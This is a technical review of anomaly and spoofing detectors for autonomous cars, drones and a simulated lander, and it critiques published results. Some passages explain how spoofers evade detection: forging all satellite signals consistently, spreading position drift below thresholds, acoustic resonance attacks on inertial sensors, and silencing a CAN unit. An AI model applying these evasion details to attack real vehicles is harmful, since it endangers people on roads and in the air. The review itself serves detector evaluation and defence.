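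The robot drove 50% faster than the cautious baseline in familiar types of environment and returned to the baseline's behaviour in new ones. At constant braking, driving 50% faster requires 2.25 times the stopping distance, so the robot in the example above would need 11.25 metres and would rely on the network for the last 6.25 metres. The thesis also reports that an earlier version drove without collisions at up to twice the speed of conventional planners, but that version did not work from camera images and used a Bayesian prior to fall back on cautious behaviour.

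A false alarm in this design only slows the robot down. If the autoencoder wrongly flagged a tenth of a familiar route, the robot's average speed would still be 43% above the baseline's. The builder can therefore set a low threshold, which would be impractical if the detector triggered an emergency brake.

Missing a novel image is more serious, because the robot then drives fast on a prediction that may be meaningless. Richter and Roy write that the system can enter arbitrary environments without concern for whether its training was appropriate. That is true only if the autoencoder reconstructs every unfamiliar place badly, which is not mathematically guaranteed. Chen, Yoon and Shao's autoencoder reconstructed an indoor track with lower error than the roads it had trained on. In a place like that, a robot relying on reconstruction error would speed up when it should slow down.

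The fallback also needs a reliable sensor. For example, a cautious planner that measures free space with lidar, which times reflected laser pulses, offers no protection if an attacker has forged the lidar signal.

### Stairs and rough ground

A slower robot may be able to respond to an alarm by just stopping. *GONet* (2018) describes a visual emergency stop for indoor robots, built on a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that learns to produce realistic images. The system uses camera images to estimate whether the robot can cross the space ahead. In live demonstrations, it could keep a robot from hitting things or falling down stairs. Stairs are a good test because a lidar that scans a single horizontal plane misses a descending step and registers the space as free. But GONet is semi-supervised, so its results don't show how a model trained only on normal images would perform.

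The main difficulty outdoors is the variety of ground. *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (2020) points out that a classifier trained to separate passable from impassable ground can be overconfident about ground that resembles neither. The paper instead proposes anomaly detection trained on the robot's own experience. This needs no human labels, because ground that the robot has crossed is passable by definition. However, the detector may mistake a harmless but unfamiliar surface, such as the first snow of the year, for a hazard.

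### Predicting crashes in a driving simulator

Stocco and Calzana built the monitor SelfOracle to predict when a simulated car will crash. They say that a steering network misbehaves if its output makes the car as a whole break one of its requirements. A wrong steering angle alone doesn't count, because nobody knows the single best angle for a given moment, and a car can recover from many small errors. In the experiments, misbehaving meant colliding or leaving the road.

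Three steering networks learned from human driving on three tracks in sunshine. In 72 simulations, each network then drove two laps of each track in sunshine and in seven other conditions: a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the cycle combined with each kind of weather. The weather and light strengthened and weakened over 60 seconds. The simulator put the car back on the road after every crash, so one run could contain many crashes.

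The gamma distribution fitted to one VAE's clean errors had shape 15 and rate 392, which gives a mean error of 0.038. The threshold is then 0.056 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.065 for a 1% rate. An average frame's error must rise by about 70% to cross the 1% threshold. Fog can cause such a rise because it changes the whole image. If an obstacle covered 1% of the image and the rest of the frame stayed the same, the error in the obstacle's area would have to be about 70 times the normal level. This kind of monitor is therefore poorly suited to detecting small objects in the road.

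An alarm counted as a success only if it came during a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the crash. At 30 miles per hour, the car was still over 50 metres from the crash when the window ended. The table gives the results for all conditions except sunshine.

| Detector | AUROC | Crashes caught, 5% threshold | Crashes caught, 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.924 | 77% | 56% |
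| Simple autoencoder, one hidden layer | 0.907 | 72% | 60% |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.911 | 56% | 11% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 4% | 0% |
| LSTM predicting the next frame | 0.915 | 10% | 4% |
| DeepRoad | 0.799 | 33% | 21% |

The frame predictor ranked windows almost as well as the VAE but caught only 10% of the crashes. Its threshold was evidently far too high, because it raised no false alarms in sunshine, where the target rate was 5%. A builder could have lowered the threshold using normal data alone. The convolutional autoencoder may have had a milder form of the same problem, since its false-alarm rate in sunshine was about 2%. A good AUROC is therefore of little use on a vehicle unless the rule for setting the threshold also works.

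The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77% detection rate, but its results give false-alarm rates of 4.6% in sunshine and 11.9% in the other conditions. The stricter threshold lowered these to 0.2% and 5.2%, but the VAE then caught only 56% of crashes.

Even the 11.9% false-alarm rate understates how often the VAE's alarm would have been on. Stocco and Calzana assume that the first false alarm starts a recovery procedure, so they don't count the false alarms that directly follow it. The convolutional autoencoder raised no alarms at the strict threshold, and its results cover 16,242 normal windows. The VAE's results at the 5% threshold cover only 8,649. If all the missing windows were repeated false alarms, the VAE flagged about 53% of the windows in which no crash was coming.

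Whether those alarms are mistakes depends on what the detector is for. Heavy rain was new to the steering network, so the VAE correctly flagged it as novel. But if the alarms were used to predict crashes, they would have stopped the car for about half of the driving it would otherwise have completed safely.

DeepRoad, the competing monitor in the last row, uses a vision model pretrained on a large public image collection to compare the current frame's features with those of the training images. By the same calculation, DeepRoad flagged about 28% of normal windows, so part of the VAE's lead at this threshold comes from raising more alarms. The VAE still has the higher AUROC. But Stocco and Calzana had to rebuild DeepRoad from its description, and their version used 3,000 training images and reduced each image's features to three numbers, so the comparison is weak evidence against monitors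 built on pretrained vision models.

### Six seconds of warning

The same study reports that SelfOracle can warn up to six seconds ahead, when a car at 30 miles per hour is still 80 metres from the crash. Its performance fell only slightly as the required warning time grew. Stocco and Calzana found this surprising and advise caution, because the bad weather on their tracks builds up smoothly and is almost always present.

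Their caution seems right. If it has been raining for 20 seconds when the car leaves the road, an alarm that started with the rain counts as an early prediction, even though it would have sounded without a crash. A detector that never switches off has the longest possible warning time, so warning time is only meaningful alongside the share of safe driving that the detector flags.

Sudden events would be a better test of early warning, since an alarm that comes before the event can't be a reaction to it. A burst of glare on an otherwise clear lap would also give a definite start time for measuring the detector's delay.

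### Attention maps

Some crashes happen in ordinary conditions because the steering network is badly trained. The camera images are normal, at least at first, so a detector that only reconstructs images has no anomaly to flag. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) therefore monitored the steering network's attention maps, which are closely related to the saliency maps that Chen and colleagues reconstructed.

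The map h(x) contains the derivative of the steering angle with respect to each pixel. A high value means a small change in that pixel would change the steering a lot. These derivatives fluctuate sharply, so ThirdEye adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their maps. On a familiar road, the high values lie along the lane edges. A few seconds before one failure, many of them had moved to the background.

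ThirdEye can score an attention map by averaging its pixels, by averaging the pixel changes from the previous map, or by having a VAE rebuild the map and using the reconstruction error. The second score worked best in a later comparison. In the formula as printed, positive and negative changes cancel, so this score equals the change in the map's average brightness. It would be zero if the network's attention moved from the road to the trees without changing in total strength.

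The paper reports that ThirdEye predicted up to 98% of more than 350 failures, up to three seconds ahead. It predicted 30% more failures than SelfOracle, and 85% more among those caused by deliberately faulty networks.

### Disagreement between steering networks

A third option is to give the same input to several steering networks and compare their outputs. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) trained copies of one network from different random starting weights and used the variance of their steering angles as the score. Suppose five networks return 3, 4, 3, 5 and 5 degrees for a sunny road and −6, 2, 10, 4 and 10 degrees for a snowy one. The average is 4 degrees in both cases, but the variance is 0.8 for the sunny road and 35.2 for the snowy one.

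They also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which needs only one trained network and runs it many times with a random 5% of its units switched off. The test recordings contained 265 failures in severe weather, in mild weather, and in sunshine with faulty networks. For each failure, they took one-second windows one, two and three seconds before the car left the road and checked whether the highest score in each window crossed the threshold.

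The table shows average F3 scores. F3 combines precision P and recall R as 10PR/(9P + R), which gives much more weight to recall.

| Detector | Severe weather | Mild weather | Faulty network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| SelfOracle | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
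| ThirdEye | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

Reconstruction error beat the ensemble of five in severe weather, but both ensembles were clearly better overall. Reconstruction was also slower, with SelfOracle taking 12.8 milliseconds per image and the small ensemble taking 2.5.

Richter and Roy used an autoencoder because, they argued, ensembles and dropout may give poor uncertainty estimates for inputs very different from the training data. Grewal and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, since their ensembles recognised severe weather without missing a failure. But those networks were tested on the track they had learned on, under different weather, whereas Richter and Roy were worried about entirely new kinds of place. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake and agree on the wrong angle.

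The order of the last two rows contradicts the ThirdEye paper, although the simulator and the recordings were largely the same. Grewal and colleagues measured windows in real seconds, while the earlier work used a fixed 15 frames even though the recordings had different frame rates. They also tried more thresholds and reported each method's result at its best threshold. ThirdEye still scored higher than SelfOracle on faulty networks, 0.84 to 0.57, as the original paper claimed. Small differences between monitors are weak evidence that one is better, because such choices can reverse a ranking.

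F3 can also be high despite many false alarms. In severe weather, one second before failure, the ensemble of five detected every failure with a precision of 42%, so more than half of its alarms were false, yet its F3 was about 0.88. The 50-network ensemble's precision was 100% in the same test, but the test included only one sunny simulation of normal driving for each of the three groups of failures, which is far too little to tell whether the detector would raise a false alarm once an hour.

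### How a faulty network makes its own images abnormal

SelfOracle shouldn't have been able to detect faulty networks on a sunny road at all. Its results by warning time suggest how it managed to:

| Time before failure | Caught by SelfOracle | Caught by ensemble of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 41% | 81% |
| 2 seconds | 49% | 96% |
| 1 second | 82% | 100% |

This is probably because a badly steered car drifts towards the edge of the road, where the camera views the road from an angle that is rare in good driving. The steering mistake therefore raises the reconstruction error. This happens only in a closed loop, and it makes the detector seem better at detecting the original fault than it is. The rise also comes late, since one second before the car leaves the road, it has 13 metres left but needs 15 to stop.

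Grewal and colleagues attribute the ensembles' success to their access to the inside of the steering model, but this may not fully explain it. They applied newly trained, sound networks to existing recordings, so the ensembles apparently had no access to the faulty network either. The ensembles apparently detected the drift from the same images as SelfOracle, and they did so earlier.

The reason they were earlier is less certain. A small shift in the car's position changes few pixels but requires a different steering angle, so it should affect a steering network more than an autoencoder. The training data also included examples of recovering from a bad position, which would have trained the networks to respond to position.

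### A lunar lander with nine faults

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared reconstruction error with seven other detectors on a much simpler system. A learned control policy lands a simulated spacecraft, using eight numbers that describe the craft's position, speed, tilt, rotation and leg contact. At each step, the policy fires one of three engines or none.

Mittag and colleagues trained the detectors on 30 normal flights of up to 500 steps. They then used nine anomalies, each in 20 flights and always starting at step 166. For five of the anomalies, they edited the readings after the flight. The other four acted during the flight, so the policy had to respond to them.

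| Anomaly | When introduced | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the readings | After the flight | Window statistics | 0.999 |
| Readings dropping to zero | After the flight | Window statistics | 0.998 |
| Readings shuffled in time | After the flight | Window statistics | 0.999 |
| Sudden shift in the readings | After the flight | Density estimate | 0.997 |
| Delayed readings | After the flight | Dynamics model | 0.697 |
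| Stuck engine command | During the flight | Density estimate | 0.919 |
| All movements too large | During the flight | Dynamics model | 0.927 |
| Movements too large when the main engine fires | During the flight | Dynamics model | 0.636 |
| Movements growing gradually too large | During the flight | Dynamics model | 0.869 |

The window statistics include the average, slope and variance of recent readings. The density estimate flags states that were rare in normal flights. The dynamics model is a set of networks that predict the next state from the current state and the policy's action. Its score is the squared error of the closest prediction.

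The autoencoder ranked fifth of eight detectors, with a mean AUROC of 0.705, and was not the best for any anomaly. The dynamics model ranked first with 0.874. The autoencoder's FPR95 ranged from 3% for its easiest anomaly to 95%, no better than guessing, for its hardest.

To get these figures, Mittag and colleagues compared each anomalous score with the score at the same step of a clean flight. On clean flights, one detector separated the later part from the earlier part with an AUROC of 0.812 because its score rises as a flight goes on. Its mean AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539 once they compared scores at the same step. Using the start of a run as normal data and the end as anomalous data, as some studies do, can make this kind of rise look like a detected anomaly.

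With the stuck engine, too, the detector responds to the consequences of the fault. The density estimate receives no information about the engine, but the spacecraft soon reaches states that are rare in normal flights.

Detection also depends heavily on the size of the fault. The dynamics model had an AUROC of 0.927 when the lander's movements were 2.2 times as large as they should have been, but 0.608 when they were 15% too large. A detector's score on "changed dynamics" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the dynamics changed.

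### Good ranking and slow alarms

The dynamics model was best at ranking anomalous steps above normal ones, but it took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, compared with 130 for the autoencoder and 49 for the window statistics. Its threshold was the highest score in a set of normal flights, while most of the other detectors used a high percentile. As a result, many anomalous steps scored higher than their normal counterparts but stayed below the threshold. The differences in delay are therefore partly due to how the thresholds were set.

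The averages are also hard to interpret because Mittag and colleagues recorded a delay of 334 steps, the time left in the flight, when a detector raised no alarm after the anomaly began. An average of 130 could mean that the autoencoder always took 130 steps, or that it reacted at once in 61% of flights and missed the anomaly in the rest. For the anomaly tied to the main engine, the dynamics model's average was exactly 334, so it missed the anomaly in all 20 flights.

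An accidental alarm also counts as a detection if it comes after the anomaly starts. A detector that raised alarms at random on 1% of steps would have an average delay of about 96 steps, which is shorter than the autoencoder's. On delayed readings, the window statistics were the fastest at 73 steps, but their AUROC was 0.533, so many of those alarms were probably accidental. Delays are only comparable between detectors that raise equally many false alarms on normal flights.

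### Why delayed observations stay hard

In the delayed-readings test, the detector receives the state from up to 10 steps earlier. The lander really was in each of these states moments before, so an autoencoder that reconstructs single states should reconstruct them well and miss the delay. A density estimate fails for the same reason. Even two consecutive delayed states are consistent with each other, because they were consecutive in the real flight.

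Only the action is out of place. If the delay is k steps, then at step t the detector receives the change from state s(t − k) to state s(t − k + 1). The action a(t − k) caused this change, but the recording pairs it with the current action a(t). A dynamics model can detect that the main engine fired and the lander didn't respond.

This works only if the two actions differ. If the policy fired the same engine at both steps, the record is identical to one from a normal flight, and no detector that uses only single transitions can tell them apart. When the actions differ, the discrepancy is the effect of one engine over one step, which is small. This probably explains why even the dynamics model had an AUROC of only 0.697 and took an average of 323 of the 334 available steps to raise an alarm.

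A detector with a longer memory could compare the whole sequences of actions and movements and look for a constant lag. A trustworthy time stamp on every reading would be simpler, because the receiver could then measure the delay directly.

The test may also make delays look harder to detect than they would be in a live flight. The delay was added to a recording, so the policy never steered by old readings. In a live flight, the policy would correct errors it had already corrected, and the lander might start swinging from side to side. The swinging could be easier to detect than the delay itself, but by then the policy might be unable to land safely.

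## Tests with spoofed satellite navigation, lidar, radar and vehicle data

The lander's delayed readings were false even though every value in them was genuine, and a careful spoofer aims for something similar. Researchers can test a detector against spoofing by simulating both the sensor and the attack, editing false values into a recording of real driving, or transmitting a false signal to real hardware. A simulated or edited attack contains only the changes its author thought of, while a transmitted signal also has side effects, such as extra radio power, that may reveal the attack. A detection rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how the researchers made the attack.

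### What a false satellite signal changes

A satellite receiver measures how long each satellite's signal took to arrive and converts the time into a distance, called a pseudorange. For satellite i, it is

rᵢ = ‖P − Sᵢ‖ + b + noise

where P is the receiver's position, Sᵢ is the satellite's position, and b is the receiver's clock error expressed in metres. With eight satellites there are eight pseudoranges but only four unknowns (three coordinates and b), so the receiver looks for the position that fits all eight best. If one signal is false, the eight usually disagree.

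A competent spoofer forges all eight satellite signals. It chooses a false position P′ and sends each signal with the delay that a receiver at P′ would measure, so the eight pseudoranges agree perfectly. For a given arrangement of satellites, normal readings form a four-dimensional surface, and the forged set lies on it. An autoencoder that receives only pseudoranges should therefore reconstruct the forged set well. The two-speed detector has the same problem when it perfectly reconstructs (200, 200), except that P′ can be a plausible position on an ordinary road.

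The detector therefore needs data that the spoofer does not control. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025), a survey of attacks on drones, lists several sources. A drone can compare its satellite position with an estimate from its own position sensors and a model of its flight, or with what its camera shows. If the attacker also replays old video, the drone can check whether shadows fall where they should for that time and place. A recording made at the same hour on the previous day would probably pass this check.

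### Why a slow drift is harder than a jump

The two-speed detector can miss a shift that is introduced gradually. Suppose it calculates the satellite speed from successive positions once a second. If a spoofer moves the reported position forward by 54 metres in one second, the two speeds differ by 54 m/s and the score is 729, far above the threshold of 0.25. If the spoofer spreads the same 54 metres evenly over a minute, the speeds differ by 0.9 m/s, the score is about 0.2, and the detector raises no alarm. Spreading a shift evenly over N steps divides the difference at each step by N and the squared error by N².

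Sideways drift is even harder to detect from speed. If a car drives at 20 m/s and its reported position drifts sideways at 5 m/s, the car appears to move at 20.6 m/s. The difference of 0.6 m/s is below the alarm level, yet the reported position leaves the lane within about a second. To catch this drift, the detector has to compare directions as well as speeds.

Adding up the differences helps, because the total is 54 metres however slowly the spoofer gets there. A common version, the cumulative sum, is

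Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + |dₜ| − k)

where dₜ is the difference at step t and k is an allowance for normal error. With k = 0.5 m and an alarm when C exceeds 5 m, a drift of 0.9 m per second triggers an alarm after 13 seconds, when the position is off by about 12 metres.

But ordinary sensor errors also add up. If worn tyres make the wheel speed wrong by 1%, a car at 20 m/s accumulates 12 metres of disagreement between its sensors every minute, even without spoofing. The allowance k has to cover this, and a spoofer who stays within k never causes an alarm. Reweighting the same two sensors can't remove this limit. The vehicle needs a better sensor or an occasional fixed reference, such as a landmark at a known position.

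*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) still describes stealthy satellite spoofing as hard to detect. Small position errors can also matter. In the review *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) shifted a car's position by less than a metre in a recording from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Every other vehicle then seemed displaced, and in one case the prediction software forecast that another car would accelerate towards the shifted car.

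### A simulated drone

Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, tested an autoencoder against gradual spoofing of a simulated drone. The drone flew to a goal while avoiding a moving obstacle. After 100 seconds, the spoofer began to blend the true position P with a target T:

P′ = (1 − α)P + αT

with α rising evenly from 0 to 1 over 50 time steps.

Their own detector uses reward estimates from the drone's controller and does not reconstruct anything. The controller learned by trial and error and includes a critic, a network that estimates how much reward the drone can still expect. In normal flight the estimate approaches zero as the drone nears its goal, but under spoofing it stayed low. The detector computes the probability that the pattern of estimates has recently changed, and raises an alarm if a recent change is the most likely explanation.

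Judging by Panda and Guo's chart of the results, this detector was almost perfectly accurate over 20 test flights. The reconstruction baseline, an LSTM autoencoder, had an elevated false-alarm rate, which they attribute to its sensitivity to harmless changes in the environment. Simple thresholds on the radio signal missed many attacks, which was almost inevitable because the simulated signals matched genuine ones in amplitude, phase and delay.

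The attack also starts more abruptly than it seems to. If the drone is hovering 100 metres from T, its reported position immediately starts to move at 2 metres per step, while its accelerometer records no corresponding acceleration. Panda and Guo argue that the blend keeps the motion consistent with inertial sensors, but comparing the two directly at the first step might well have revealed the attack. A more patient spoofer would raise α slowly at first.

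All the attacks also pulled the reported position towards the same point. A spoofer who wants to steal a drone would more likely make the reported position move normally to the drone's goal while the drone itself flew elsewhere. The critic computes its estimates from the reported position, so they might look normal during such an attack.

### Road recordings with edited positions

*GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (Mohammadi, Ahmari and colleagues, 2025) tests a detector on recordings from a Honda test vehicle in the San Francisco Bay Area, with false positions edited in. A network receives ten consecutive readings of speed, direction and elapsed time and predicts how far the car moved east–west and north–south. The detector compares this prediction with the movement that the satellite positions imply. The method resembles a masked autoencoder that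 always hides the satellite position.

On clean data, the largest differences were 1.79 metres in displacement and 2.91 m/s in speed, which became the thresholds for detecting large attacks. The gradual attacks shifted the position in 101 steps of 1.41 metres, each below the displacement threshold. A second rule, adapted from the clustering method DBSCAN, flags any displacement error more than five standard deviations from the average. The tests included 25 runs of each kind of attack.

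| Edited attack | False readings caught | Normal readings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Moving car appears to take another path | 100% | 98.62% |
| Parked car appears to move | 98.9% | 100% |
| Moving car appears parked | 99.16% | 100% |
| 101 small steps | 100% | 99.18% |

The paper also gives an accuracy of 98.38% for the small steps, which is lower than both percentages in the last row. Accuracy is a weighted average of those two percentages, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong.

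The detector does not really solve the problem of gradual attacks. Mohammadi and colleagues criticise older methods for judging each reading separately, but their second rule does the same with a lower threshold. The rule catches every step only if that threshold, five standard deviations, is less than about 1.4 metres. A spoofer who takes steps below the threshold could again go undetected.

The threshold hardly adapts, either. The running average starts with the weight of 120,000 clean readings, so even if the rule accepted all 101 false steps as normal, they would move the average by only about a millimetre. This at least prevents an attacker from quickly shifting the threshold until drift passes as normal.

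The steps may also have come quickly. The network compares positions ten times a second. If the reported position moved one step per comparison, the small steps added up to a fast drift of 14 m/s, about the speed of city traffic. At ten comparisons a second, accepting 99.18% of normal readings also means nearly 300 false alarms an hour.

### Physical rules instead of learned ones

Mohammadi and colleagues' network learns some ordinary mechanics, such as that distance is speed multiplied by time. Engineers can write such relations, called physical invariants, directly into a detector. In a steady turn, for example, a car's sideways acceleration equals its speed multiplied by its rate of turning. At 20 m/s and 0.1 radians per second, the accelerometer should read 2 m/s². If it reads 0.5 m/s², one of the three sensors is wrong or the car is sliding.

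An invariant holds even at speeds that never occurred in training, where an autoencoder may extrapolate arbitrarily. It also needs normal data only to set the threshold. Someone has to know the relation and its exceptions, but the relations between position, speed and rotation, at least, are well known. An invariant cannot detect a false reading that satisfies it.

Learned and physical methods can also be combined. In *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compute residues, which are sequences highly sensitive to anomalies, and pass them to a transformer, a network that weighs all parts of a sequence against one another. They report higher accuracy than earlier methods in simulations and experiments. Removing normal motion before learning makes sense because the remaining signal is small and varies less with the manoeuvre.

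### Spoofed radio signals recorded from hardware

Tests of satellite spoofing with real equipment usually use the Texas Spoofing Test Battery (TEXBAT) from the University of Texas at Austin. *GNSS Signal Authentication via Power and Distortion Monitoring* (2017) describes it as a public set of high-fidelity recordings of attacks by the most advanced civil spoofer then disclosed. According to *Spotr* (2020), each recording lasts 400 seconds, with no spoofing in the first 100, and the attacks shift the position by 600 metres or the time by 2 microseconds. The two shifts are the same size, since light travels 600 metres in 2 microseconds.

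The recordings contain the raw radio signal, which includes details that are lost in a computed position. To measure a delay, the receiver slides a copy of the satellite's code along the incoming signal to find where the two match, which appears as a peak. A spoofer usually places its own peak on top of the genuine one, raises its power and then drags it away. Unless the spoofer cancels the genuine signal, two peaks remain.

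*SPREE* (2016), a spoofing-resistant receiver, checks for that extra peak and found one in all the spoofed TEXBAT recordings. It needs no training data. *A GPS spoofing detection and classification correlator-based technique using the LASSO* (2020) instead fits the incoming pattern as a sum of a few shifted peaks. Its test used a recording in which the spoofer slowly shifted the receiver's clock, at offsets of 0.2 to 0.5 chips (elements of the satellite's code), or roughly 60 to 150 metres.

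At this level, a slow attack gives a detector of distorted peaks more time to work than a fast one does. At a drift of 1 m/s, the false peak takes almost five minutes to move one chip away from the true one, and until then the two overlap and distort each other. However, reflections from buildings arrive slightly late and distort the peak in a similar way.

The power and distortion study tested its monitor on 27 recordings. Six contained spoofing, fourteen had strong reflections, four had jamming and three had little interference. An autoencoder that takes in the shape of the correlation peak would need a comparable test. Its training data would also have to include recordings from city streets, because without them it would probably mistake reflections from tall buildings for spoofing.

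In the spoofed TEXBAT recordings, the attack always comes after the normal part, so a score that merely rises over time could appear to detect the attack, as in the lander benchmark. Two clean recordings, one from a stationary receiver and one from a moving receiver, allow a fairer comparison. Each spoofed recording contains billions of samples but only one attack.

### Sound against inertial sensors

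Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure motion with tiny moving parts, which resonate at particular frequencies. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, another review of sensor security, explain how an attacker can exploit this with sound. The sound shakes the moving part, and the sensor's electronics can turn the fast vibration into an apparently slow one. If the sensor takes ωₛ readings a second and the sound has frequency ω, the output contains the frequency

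|ω − m·ωₛ|

where m is the whole number closest to ω/ωₛ. For a sensor with 1,000 readings a second, a tone at 5,001 Hz becomes a sway at 1 Hz.

A drone might well sway at 1 Hz in a breeze, so an autoencoder that receives only this sensor's data could reconstruct the false signal, whereas a harsh vibration would give a high error. With several sensors, the relation between them may reveal the attack, because real rocking also changes the camera's view. Zhang and colleagues report that some flight controllers carry several inertial sensors with different resonances, so one tone does not affect them all equally. Comparing two such sensors works like the two-speed detector and needs little or no learning.

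The longest range that Xiao and colleagues found for acoustic attacks on sensors other than microphones is 7.7 metres. The attacker also has to know the sensor's resonant frequency and usually needs an amplifier, which makes the equipment hard to carry. For attacks with radio interference, the attacker generally has to be even closer. A moving car is therefore hard to attack, though a parked car or a hovering drone may be easier.

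### Lidar

A lidar attacker fires laser pulses at the sensor, timed to look like reflections. This can create points where there is no object, remove a real object by overwriting or masking its reflections, or shift the position that the vehicle computes from its surroundings. Zhang and colleagues note that the attacker can control only a limited number of points within a narrow angle. Creating a false object within 5 metres of a modern lidar remains difficult, because a close object needs a dense and precise set of points.

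A reconstruction detector for lidar would usually take either a range image, in which each pixel holds the distance measured in one direction, or the list of points. Averaging the error over the whole scan is a poor way to detect a false car. Suppose the range image has 64 by 1,024 pixels, and a spoofer places 200 points 20 metres closer than the background. Even if the autoencoder restores the background perfectly, these points add only 200 × 400 / 65,536, or about 1.2 m², to the mean squared error.

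Normal errors can easily be larger. If the autoencoder misplaces the edges of real objects by one pixel, some distances will be wrong by 20 metres. With such errors in 1% of the pixels, the mean squared error is 4 m², and if the share varies between 0.7% and 1.3%, the mean ranges from 2.8 to 5.2 m². The false car adds too little error to stand out from that variation. Scoring small regions separately reduces the dilution, but the training data contain many cars, and an autoencoder that rebuilds real cars well may still rebuild a false one well.

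Checks based on how lidar works can detect a false car without judging whether it looks like one. A real car blocks the laser, so no reflections should come from the road directly behind it, but the sensor can still measure the road between the scattered points of a false car. When an attacker removes a real car from the data, the empty space behind it may remain. Zhang and colleagues list checks of laser physics, of occlusion (which objects hide which) and of stability over time. They say these checks exploit attackers' lack of precision and difficulty sustaining an error from frame to frame.

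The time check may miss a false object that moves plausibly, as it must to deceive the tracking software. A car that appears from nowhere 10 metres ahead is suspicious, but Zhang and colleagues consider a moving false object at medium range more practical for the attacker. The tracking software follows this object over several frames, the prediction software predicts that it will cross the vehicle's path, and the vehicle brakes hard.

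They also delayed the lidar data in a nuScenes recording by one second while leaving the camera data unchanged. A detector that combines camera and lidar then missed a vehicle only 10 metres ahead. As with the lander's delayed readings, reconstructing scans one at a time could not reveal the delay, but checking the lidar against the camera could. The experiment used an edited recording and tested the perception model rather than any monitor.

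### Radar

An automotive radar sends out chirps, which are short signals of changing frequency, and computes distance and relative speed from the echoes. An attacker who imitates the chirps can add a false object, move a real one or change its apparent direction. A strong enough signal hides real objects. According to Zhang and colleagues, the attacker doesn't need to know the radar's settings in advance and can estimate the timing and slope of the chirps by listening. Instead of a transmitter, some attacks use a specially structured tag that alters the reflection.

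A detector can reconstruct the radar's range–Doppler map, an image with distance on one axis and relative speed on the other. Jamming raises the signal level across much of the map, which should produce a high error. A false car adds a single peak, much like those of real cars in the training data, so the error may hardly change. This is an expectation based on the method, not a measured result. It suggests reporting detection rates for jamming and false objects in separate columns, because a high average could come from jamming alone.

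Physical checks are again simple. If the radar measures an object approaching at 5 m/s, the distance should fall by half a metre in a tenth of a second. An attacker who changes the echo's delay without changing its frequency to match fails this check. A more capable attacker can control both, and then the radar needs either chirps that the attacker can't predict or another sensor for comparison. Zhang and colleagues list randomised frequency patterns among the defences.

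### Messages inside a car and at a charging station

Inside a car, control units exchange speeds, steering angles and pedal positions over a shared line called the CAN bus. An attacker with access to it can send messages that appear to come from another unit. A recurrent autoencoder suits these data because it reconstructs a window of consecutive values. Suppose the real unit reports a brake pressure of 30 while the attacker keeps sending 0. The window then alternates between 30 and 0, a pattern no driver could produce by braking, so its reconstruction error is high. If the attacker silences the real unit first, the window contains a steady 0, which is normal, and the attack can be detected only by comparing it with other signals, such as the car's deceleration. Abboush and colleagues' denoising autoencoder learned such relations between signals, but they tested it only on faults.

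*FALCON-C* (Bean and Manias, 2026) applied an autoencoder to network traffic at charging stations for electric cars, a different problem from checking signals inside the car. The inputs were statistics, such as duration and packet sizes, about each flow (a complete exchange between two computers). The attacks were scans for weaknesses and floods of traffic, sent as real network traffic on a hardware testbed that included a commercial charger.

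The detector flagged all of the more than 547,000 malicious flows. There were only 82 normal flows, and the reported percentages imply that 65 were used for training and 17 for testing. With a threshold of 0.6, the detector accepted all 17 test flows but flagged 7 of the 65 training flows. Zero false alarms in 17 flows is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 16%.

Bean and Manias then noticed that several of the wrongly flagged flows had errors near 1.6, so they also treated errors between 1.5 and 1.6 as normal. This reduced the false alarms in training to two without missing any attacks. But they chose the band after inspecting the errors of both normal and malicious flows. A flow with an error of 1.55 now passes while one with an error of 1.2 is flagged, and nothing in the reconstruction method explains why. Testing the rule requires new normal flows.

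The network addresses may also have made the task easier. Bean and Manias converted them to numbers and found that a few source addresses were strongly associated with normal traffic. If these addresses remained among the 151 inputs, the autoencoder could partly have learned which computers were harmless. They acknowledge that floods and scans are easy to notice from traffic volume, and that detecting false commands inside otherwise normal messages would very likely require the message contents. For comparison, they cite an earlier autoencoder that caught 98.6% of flooding attacks at charging stations, but only 52% of its alarms were correct.

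### How realistic the attacks are

The studies with detection tests differ in how they produced the false data, and most of those with vehicle positions did not transmit anything.

| Work | False data | Method | How researchers made the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda and Guo | Drone position | Critic's estimates, with an autoencoder for comparison | Simulated |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Car position | Prediction from speed and direction | Edited into road recordings |
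| *SPREE* | Satellite radio signal | Search for extra peaks | Recorded from a real spoofer, and generated with commercial simulators |
| Bean and Manias | Charging-station traffic | Autoencoder | Sent over a testbed network |

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on attacks and defences for autonomous vehicles. Researchers had tested only four of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system that combines several sensors. This matters because a car that disappears from the lidar data may still be visible to the camera. Zhang and colleagues also note that some lidar attacks used simulated sets of points, and they consider it unclear how reliably a real laser could produce them. Xiao and colleagues likewise warn that attack studies tend to assume conditions that favour the attacker.

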